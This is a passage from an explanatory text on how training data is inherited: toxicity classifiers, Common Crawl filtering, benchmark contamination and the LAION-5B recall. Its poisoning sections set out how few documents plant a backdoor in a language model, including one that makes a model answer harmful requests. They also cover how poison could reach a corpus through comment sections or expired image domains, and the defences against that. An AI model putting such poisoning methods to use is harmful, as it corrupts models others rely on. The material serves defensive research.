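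Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The paper on the UDDIA method took its comparison figures from an earlier paper. When UDDIA and the older methods were rescored a few months after its publication, its worst-case toxicity score had fallen from 33.2% to 23.6%, but its standing against most of the older methods had worsened. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop. They advised researchers to publish the text their models generate, record the date of scoring, and rescore all older text before making comparisons. Rescoring will be impossible once Perspective closes.

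### German tweets and uncivil politicians

Perspective gives German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and found that the median score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, which suggests that the drop did not occur simply because translation softens text. On average, a platform using Perspective would have moderated four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translation.

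The German scores also suggested a fault inside the model, because the ten most common exact values made up more than 10% of all scores. Nogara and colleagues checked whether umlauts or particular words were responsible and found that neither was. They couldn't investigate further without access to the model. Several earlier studies had compared toxicity across languages. One found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones, but part of that difference may have come from Perspective.

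Perspective's scores are too low in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi term of abuse that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used Perspective to check results from the language model GPT-4.1 and could not reproduce a link between weaker democracy and incivility. The paper attributes this to Perspective's low scores in languages with little training data, which are more common in weaker democracies.

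Some early errors had a clear cause. In Jigsaw's own tests, the model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that the training comments contained too few harmless mentions of such identities, so the model treated the word "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw published the problem, and the scores improved. The dialect bias is harder to trace because the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments could each have caused it, and outsiders lack the records to tell which did.

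Perspective does worst when researchers use it to measure something other than toxicity. Political scientists often use it for incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2025 test by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility. The best F1 score it reached, at any cutoff, was 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags:

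F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. Suppose a set of politicians' tweets includes 100 uncivil ones, and a classifier flags 200 tweets, 50 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.25, because three quarters of the tweets it flags are civil, and its recall is 0.5, because it misses half of the uncivil ones. Its F1 score is therefore 0.33.

Perspective did better when the human raters used its own definition of toxicity. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), it reached an F1 of 0.63 on random tweets and 0.73 on those where the raters agreed. F1 also tends to be lower when the target is rare, so the figures are not strictly comparable. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found a correlation of only 0.29 between Perspective's scores and people's ratings of whole transcripts of American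 television news.

### Better than the alternatives

A researcher who rejected Perspective for another public classifier would still usually have done worse. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well classifiers found hate speech in 240,000 random tweets from a single day, each labeled by three people. Perspective beat the best open-source model in every language except German, where the two were nearly equal. In French it scored 37.7% against 16%. It also scored higher in the United States and India, but much lower in Nigeria, with 8.6% against 30.9% for the best open-source model.

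These figures are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A random ranking would score roughly the share of tweets that are hateful, which averaged 0.7%. Perspective's 10.1% in English is far better than chance but much too low for a platform to delete tweets without human review. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful often ranked near the top. The classifiers scored much higher on the datasets that academics normally use, averaging 40% across all models, compared with 9.4% on the random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues chose their models in August 2024, and the two general language models they tried were small, so newer ones may well beat Perspective.

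Perspective's accuracy was a good reason for any one researcher to choose it, but it did not prevent many studies from failing in the same way. If 50 studies of online discourse had used 50 different, slightly worse classifiers, some of their results for German text would have disagreed, and researchers might have investigated the reason sooner.

Perspective may also look worse than its competitors because more people could examine it. Jigsaw published documentation, training datasets and tests of Perspective's biases, and ran a public competition on one of those biases. Hartmann and colleagues warn that no comparable evidence exists for closed commercial tools, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse.

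### What Detoxify inherits

Jigsaw's openness also let others build on its data. It released labeled comments for three Kaggle competitions, including about 2 million from the commenting platform Civil Comments, according to Jigsaw's *Research*. The company Unitary used the data from all three to train Detoxify, a set of small classifiers that anyone can download. Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify the most used open alternative to Perspective.

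A user who keeps a copy of Detoxify has a classifier that will never change or disappear. But Detoxify was trained on the same kind of labels as Perspective, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and any mistakes the raters made. Its documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It also covers only seven languages.

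*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective's and Detoxify's scores for English-language tweets, compared with 0.72 between Perspective's and those of OpenAI's moderation tool. Some of this agreement is surely correct, since both Perspective and Detoxify detect obvious abuse. But confirming a Perspective result with Detoxify is not really an independent check, because both may rate a harmless sentence in dialect as toxic for the same wrong reason.

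A model trained on Jigsaw's data inherits Jigsaw's definition. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify to measure incivility among US legislators and took its definition of toxic language from Perspective. It chose a cutoff of 0.82 after checking posts by hand. That check fits the cutoff to the posts, but no cutoff can make a classifier recognize a kind of incivility it never learned. A developer who trains another model on Detoxify's outputs will pass on the same limits, possibly without knowing that Jigsaw had any part in them.

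### After 31 December

Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026. Its notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, attributes this to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Discourse, which makes forum software, has told its users to switch to general language models, but these can also make the same mistakes as one another. Some researchers are finishing work with Perspective. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) published a study in May that used it to score posts on X from the 2024 US election.

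Withdrawing a service harms research more than withdrawing a dataset. Copies of the "droopy" photographs may survive on many computers, but nobody outside Google has a copy of Perspective's model. After the closure, no one can check an old score or give a new language model a score comparable with HELM's.

To preserve some of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, through it between May and August 2026 and published the scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Perspective gives no version number, so each score is labelled only with the time of the request. Researchers can use the archive to compare another classifier with Perspective on these texts, but not to score new ones.

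Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective API. Its makers should number every version and keep old ones available, state exactly what the scores measure, and report accuracy for each language. The scores should show how much people disagree about a comment. The model and the raters' instructions should be public, and outsiders should audit them regularly. To end circular evaluation, developers should not use the same tool to label training data and to test the models built from it. They could easily adopt this last rule now by using a different test, preferably one with human labels.

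None of the existing classifiers that Hartmann and colleagues examined meets even the first two requirements, fixed versions and a clearly stated purpose. Some of the requirements conflict in practice. A classifier that considers who is speaking and who is the target would wrongly flag fewer harmless jokes, but it would need more personal data about both. The researchers would like Jigsaw to release its models and rating instructions, or to hand the project to someone else. Meta made a similar transfer in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, a testing platform it had started, to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues have not worked out what a successor would cost, and research grants usually run out long before a classifier stops needing maintenance.

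## Common Crawl and the filters applied to it

Perspective is one of several filters that developers run over web text before training a language model on it. Most of the text in open training sets comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organization has been building since 2007. By mid-2024 it held 100 snapshots of the web. OpenAI and Anthropic also crawl the web themselves, but most other teams lack the money and expertise to do that, so they download the same archive and clean it in much the same way.

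### One archive behind many corpora

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. All three are large open collections of training text. Dolma 3 is the training text of Olmo 3, a successor to the model whose tokenizer ModernBERT reuses.

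Counting documents slightly overstates the dependence on Common Crawl. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list 9.67 billion web pages among 9.97 billion available documents. However, they gave scientific papers and code extra weight in training, so the web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens in the final mix. Another 2.6% came from FineMath, a collection of mathematical pages that other developers had picked out of Common Crawl. Outsiders can't work out this share for closed models.

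A page kept by two corpora may appear to have passed two independent checks. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used this idea to choose Arabic training text. They found that over 40% of the tokens in the major Arabic web corpora duplicated text in another of those corpora, and they kept only pages that appeared in at least two. A model trained on those pages scored slightly better than one trained on the best single corpus (0.161 against 0.154), so agreement between corpora did carry some information.

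The corpora were not independent votes on a document's quality. CulturaX draws partly on the multilingual version of C4, and C4 and CulturaX share more than 9 billion tokens of Arabic. Similarly, a spam dataset from 2022 mostly repeated the SMS Spam Collection. The best single corpus, ArabicWeb24, lost only 6% of its documents when Alrashed and Orabona removed duplicates, which suggests that good text often appears in only one corpus.

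### From 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion

Common Crawl stores a web page as HTML, which mixes the page's text with code. The first step is to extract the text. For a blog post with a recipe, a menu bar, a cookie notice and readers' comments, extraction drops most of the menu and the notice but usually keeps the comments.

Next, simple rules remove whole pages or single lines based on the web address, length, share of symbols and amount of repetition. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested a rule from C4, an older corpus, that deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. It would delete the list of ingredients from the recipe page. The rule raised test scores but removed about 30% of all tokens, so for FineWeb they replaced it with one that drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end with punctuation. A page with 30 lines of ingredients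 and four lines of instructions would fall just below that limit and be dropped.

A language detector then removes pages that are not in English, another program removes duplicates, and a quality classifier scores what remains. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, and the rules and the language detector left 38.7 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across documents and left 9.7 billion, or one in 26 of the original documents.

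The quality classifier's score also determines how often a document appears in training. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents on a topic are left out and the top 5% appear seven times. A document that is wrongly given a high score can therefore be repeated several times.

Developers disagree most about duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed them across all 96 snapshots, and the resulting model hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed. It contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online and turn up again in later snapshots, while junk often appears only once. They then removed duplicates only within each snapshot. Ettinger and colleagues agree that frequent copies are a weak sign of quality, but they removed duplicates everywhere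 and then repeated the documents that their classifier rated highly.

Otherwise the methods are alike. Gowtham, Sai Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, call the core design of such pipelines "largely homogeneous" and say that they differ mainly in how much they remove. They were presenting a rival pipeline for their company, so they had a reason to make the others look alike, but their own has the same steps:

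| Step | FineWeb | Dolma 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | Apex |
| Rules | MassiveText's, most of C4's, three new ones | DCLM's, slightly changed | MassiveText's, new ones for single lines |
| English detection | fastText, score of at least 0.65 | fastText, score of at least 0.65 | fastText, score of at least 0.65 |
| Duplicates | Removed within each snapshot | Removed across snapshots | Removed across snapshots |
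| Quality classifier | Only in FineWeb-Edu | Modelled on DCLM's | DCLM's and a second one |

(MassiveText is the corpus that DeepMind built for its model Gopher, and fastText is a free program for fast text classification.)

The three pipelines even use the same cutoff for English, so a dialect that fastText gives a low score will be scarce in all three corpora.

Teams that select text by scores on the same tests will tend to keep the same kinds of page, even if they never copy one another. Penedo and colleagues chose between designs by training more than 70 small models and comparing their scores on eight tests. Gowtham and colleagues evaluated their pipeline on the same eight, and trained their second classifier to find pages that resemble those tests' training questions. Each team had good reasons for its choices, since better scores are the best evidence available.

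### A classifier that learned from Llama

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a small classifier rated as educational. Its makers had 15 trillion tokens to sort, far too many to rate with a large language model at a reasonable cost, so they had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate a sample of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. Their instructions focused on primary- and middle-school knowledge to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages.

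They then trained the small classifier on 410,000 of these ratings. The classifier uses an existing model to turn the text into a list of numbers, then computes a score from those numbers with a simple formula. They adjusted only the formula during training. They kept every page that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb.

This is distillation, with Llama as the teacher, and no person rated any of the training pages. The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the other 50,000 pages, but Llama had labeled those too, so the test was circular, like checking a copy of Perspective against Perspective's own labels.

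The filter helps models score higher on exam-style tests. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, with 350 billion tokens each. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, against 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% against 46%.

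The educational filter also changes the mix of topics in the training data and the kinds of text the model predicts well. FineWeb-Edu contains more about teaching, history and politics than FineWeb does, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, while the model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting Reddit posts and a set of tweets collected for research on African-American English. So a filter that doesn't target toxicity also made a model worse at predicting a kind of text that Perspective too often wrongly flags as toxic.

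The classifier and its output have since become upstream components. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists both FineWeb-Edu and FineMath, whose makers used a similar classifier, among its model's training data. Llama's ratings shaped the classifier, the classifier selected the text, and the text trained EngGPT2, which someone else could now fine-tune to sort customer complaints. That person would have little reason to wonder how Llama rated text for educational value. Unfiltered FineWeb has also been reused in other datasets, including *GneissWeb* (2025), which starts from it and applies its own filters.

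### Educational or Wikipedia-style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores pages on what they teach or on their style. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49.

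An average rise of 0.3 points matters only for documents near the cutoff. According to the paper's abstract, rewriting reversed the classifier's decision to accept or reject about 7% of documents, while the main text gives 6% for this classifier. Average scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. All three classifiers use the same existing model to turn text into numbers, so their results are not independent confirmations.

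The bias seems to come partly from the teacher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 documents by the criteria Llama had followed, with three students rating each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a newer version. The researchers had picked the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

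The higher scores for rewritten pages may be justified if a well-organized page teaches better than a messy one. The human ratings don't settle this, because they compare people with Llama, not the original pages with the rewritten ones. The rewriting model may also have added or lost information. Still, scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined, including ones such as literature, where an encyclopedic tone is not the same as educational value.

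A filter can be useful even if its criteria are odd. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality classifiers improve models by discarding bad text, not by keeping text that resembles the good examples they were trained on. One of the classifiers it examined favored short texts. If the main benefit comes from removing gibberish and spam, a developer can lower the cutoff and lose fewer harmless pages, though more bad ones will get through.

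### Exam questions near the top

Quality classifiers also tend to favour the questions that developers later use to test their models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 test questions and their answers into 99,965 ordinary web documents, then ranked all of them with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked them high. Both had learned from examples that resemble exam material. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on Llama's ratings of pages for school teaching, and the DCLM classifier on questions with clear answers.

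Suppose that one web document in a million contains a leaked test question, and a developer keeps only the top 5%. If every leaked question is in that 5%, its share of the corpus becomes

(1 / 1,000,000) / 0.05 = 20 / 1,000,000,

or 20 times what it was. A model trained on the filtered text is more likely to have seen the answers, and its makers may credit the filter with an improvement that is partly memory.

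OLMo 2's developers filtered its training data with the DCLM classifier. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions in that data, compared with 1% in the first OLMo's. The share that actually leaked is probably smaller, because their search also counted common phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions they found than on the rest, but Mistral-7B, from another developer, also scored 5.4 points higher on them. Mistral-7B's training data may contain the same questions, or those questions may be easier.

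For their French and English models, Godey and colleagues trained a classifier to rate text on accuracy, clarity and general usefulness. It did not raise the ranking of test questions. A language model used as a judge rated their models' writing above that of comparable models, but their models did worse on the standard tests. A team that wants good scores therefore has a reason to go back to the usual filters.

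### About 250 documents at every size

Anyone can publish a web page, so a corpus built from a crawl is open to data poisoning. Researchers used to think the size of the corpus gave some protection. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100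 were not enough.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison in the largest model's training text came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For a model with 600 million parameters, trained on the usual 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. That is about 22 times their share for the larger model, but the result was similar. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which seems to offset the larger amount of clean text. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger phrase, so training on it probably does little to make the model unlearn the response.

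Dilution works better against bad text in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed random corrupted text into training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*,

where ε is the share of corrupted text and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its training. If clean text is added while the amount of corrupted text stays the same, ε falls and so does the damage. A planted trigger is different because its effect depends mostly on how many examples the model sees.

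The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000. A developer can't assume that adding more inherited data to a small poisoned set will weaken the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In pretraining, they tested only simple behaviours, producing gibberish and, in a second experiment, switching from English to German. More training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. Their models were trained on about 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170. It is unknown whether 250 documents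 would still be enough to plant a backdoor in that model.

### From a comment to a corpus

In these experiments the poisoned documents went straight into the training text. A real attacker would first have to get them into the crawl and past the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. (Attackers have other routes, such as changing the images behind old links or tampering with a finished model's weights.)

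They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with their own, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. The chance that a planted comment ends up in the corpus is the product of three numbers:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

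In a scan of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The rules let 28.8% of the pages through, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055). None of these filters checks for attacks. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant.

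At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could produce that many. They also point out that Wikipedia, the target of earlier research on poisoning, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering.

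The estimate is probably too high for two reasons. First, in a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the chance would fall to about 0.03%. Second, some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored page doesn't show.

The figure of 250 is also hard to carry over from one study to the other. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect, and an attacker who needed more of them would have to try far more pages.

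### Why advertisements fail

An advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites without asking each owner, but the text of those advertisements does not seem to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 of its pages and found no text advertisements. In 93% of the slots they found only an empty placeholder. A browser fills these placeholders by running a script after the page loads, but Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

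Some crawlers run scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages again in a full browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. The little remaining text was automatic suggestions from Google or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser. Browser makers separated the frames for other security reasons, but the separation also protects training data.

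### What instruction tuning leaves behind

Reaching the corpus is only half of what an attacker needs, since the effect must also last. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured one. They then applied instruction tuning, which trains a base model on example requests and good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. This second stage contained no poison. The table shows the shift in preference, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned:

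| Parameters | Shift in the base model | Shift after instruction tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Poisoning affected base models of every size about equally, but the larger ones lost more of the bias during instruction tuning. The figures for the two largest models rest on small differences, so the apparent rise from 4% to 14% may be due to chance. With a hundredth of the poison, the largest base model still shifted by 11.2 points, and 2.3 points remained after instruction tuning.

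Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a different behaviour and found that it survived later clean training more strongly as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, so large models cannot be assumed safe. Clean training can correct a general preference between two car makers because it comes up in ordinary questions, but a response to one particular trigger may never come up. This could explain why the results differ, though the two studies also used different models and training methods.

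None of these experiments produced a small classifier for spam or toxicity. But Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which planted behaviour carried over from a base model to later tasks, so developers can't rely on fine-tuning to remove it. They also can't search for poison in training text they have never seen, such as ModernBERT's 2 trillion tokens.

### Defences for the crawl and the websites

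Current filters assess each page as a whole and don't separate the article from visitor comments. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction tools remove comments or pass them through stricter filters. This would discard some useful text, since comments include corrections and good answers to questions. Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare snapshots of a page and flag text that visitors added between them.

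Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose, which removes some kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in only about 1% of documents, but plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting therefore helps most against text that looks strange, which a careful reader or a good filter might catch anyway.

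Websites can require accounts, limit how fast one visitor can post, and moderate repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there would protect a large part of the crawl. Similarly, the teams building the Dolma 3 and DCLM corpora use the same extraction program, so an option in it to mark comments would be available to both.

The makers of open corpora publish their filters, so an attacker can test text against them in private. Graf and colleagues tried this by having a language model revise planted comments after each failure, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. They are more worried about languages with little text online, where a few active posters could supply a noticeable share of the training data.

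## LAION-5B and the recall of a dataset already in use

Common Crawl has also supplied training data for image generators, through lists of links. LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. LAION (2023), the non-profit that made it, took the entries from Common Crawl and offers only the links, not the images. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) presented it in *LAION-5B* as an open dataset for training models on noisy image-text pairs, without expensive hand-made labels.

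LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each caption fit its image, and dropped the pairs with low scores. LAION-5B could therefore be missing correctly captioned photographs of things CLIP doesn't recognize. LAION later trained its own versions of CLIP on 400 million of the selected pairs, and they performed about as well as the original.

Storing the images would take several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user instead runs a program that downloads whatever is at the listed addresses. By then, some images have gone and others have changed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), using LAION-400M, an earlier list of 408 million images. About five months after its release, 175 million of the images had changed at least slightly. Two teams that name the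 same dataset may therefore have trained on noticeably different images.

### Expired web addresses

These changes can also be deliberate. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can take over the name. The new owner can put a different picture at the old address, and the list will still pair it with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's maker and its later users see different content. LAION ran its filters before the swap, so the new picture doesn't have to get past them, as text planted on a web page would.

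In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. Some of those domains were expensive or not for sale, but $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000. The share on expired domains was higher in older lists, such as PubFig, a 2010 set of celebrity faces, where it was 6.48%. Even new lists contain expired domains, since collecting one can take a year. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

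A much smaller share is enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, in their own copy and trained a CLIP-type model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of trials. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none. The one suspicious domain they found, in another dataset, belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

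### A checksum for every image

A dataset's publisher can defend against swapped images by publishing a checksum with each link. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and with a good method even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. The download program recomputes the checksum of each image and discards any image whose checksum doesn't match the published one. This stops every swap made after the publisher computed the checksums.

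A checksum check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes its pictures or saves them in a new format. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC3M, a list of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the checksums of the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, apparently without catching any attacks. A perceptual fingerprint, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a picture to match the fingerprint, so the publisher of an old list has to either accept that risk or lose most of the data.

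Checksums also don't help if nobody verifies them. PubFig and another face dataset already had checksums, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added checksums, including LAION's, and the most popular download program added an option to verify them. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no checksums.

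### Abuse images in the list

A checksum can confirm that an image hasn't changed, but it can't detect that the image was harmful from the start. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B linked to child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how the study compared fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, then used similarity searches and classifiers to find new candidates. The researchers didn't view the images. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported the images' web addresses to child-protection centres in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could.

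The study found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the researchers examined just over 32 million entries and thought 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount".

LAION (2024) later counted 2,236 matching links and called this a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. LAION compared its images' checksums with Thiel's and with 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organizations, so the bound covers only material that somebody had already identified. The comparison would have missed a resized copy of a known image, because its checksum differs. At least 1,400 of the 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied matched nothing, and some of those may belong to images that LAION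 had saved in a slightly different form.

Even 3,226 cases would be only about one in 1.8 million entries. Most faults in training data would hardly matter at that rate, but each of these images records the abuse of a child, and possessing even one is a crime in most countries.

### Eight months to a cleaned list

LAION withdrew LAION-5B, LAION-400M and other derived datasets on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It complained that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs.

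The checksums that LAION had computed in early 2023 because of the poisoning study now let it search for known abuse images without opening any of them. It removed the 2,236 links and about 65 million others where the image had been automatically rated as almost certainly sexual or otherwise unsafe and the text contained suspicious words. A stricter version of the list leaves out about 176 million links.

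This larger cut also protects the people who clean old copies. LAION couldn't publish a list of only the 2,236 links, because it would be a directory of abuse material. Instead, someone with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete every link missing from the new list. The deleted links include millions of harmless ones, so the owner never learns which were illegal.

### No register of owners

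LAION had no register of the people who had downloaded its list, so it could not write to them as a carmaker writes to the owners of recalled cars. The nearest thing to a count came from Carlini and colleagues, who had bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets and logged the requests for images. They recorded more than 800 downloads, but they had only scrambled internet addresses, not names. Users of Re-LAION-5B have to state their affiliation, so LAION could contact at least those users about another fault.

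LAION could take down its list, but the images were on other people's websites and on its users' computers. Many users had taken only part of the list. LAION-Aesthetics and another dataset, PMD, consist almost entirely of images from the English part of LAION-5B, so a recall has to reach people who may not know that their data came from it. PBS reported that Stanford wanted anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it, but nobody knows how many did.

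A later case shows that deleting a dataset achieves little once others have built on it. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful pictures of minors in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. The rate, about one in a thousand, is far higher than in LAION-5B. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and the website offering it removed the images after the centre sent a notice. But of the 50 academic projects the centre reviewed, 13 had used the images, and 29 had used a classifier trained on them and so had no images to delete.

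The same is true of anyone running Stable Diffusion, a series of image generators trained on parts of LAION-5B. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which doesn't change if the images are later deleted. The Stanford report therefore recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Yet *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that many older models, trained without filtering for such material, were still readily available. Researchers were still running experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2026.

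### What retraining removes

The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the harmful images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the gold standard but say it can be prohibitively expensive, and that whoever discovers the problem may have to persuade another developer to do it. Retraining a small classifier costs little, but it requires the training data, which the 29 projects that borrowed the NudeNet classifier may not have had.

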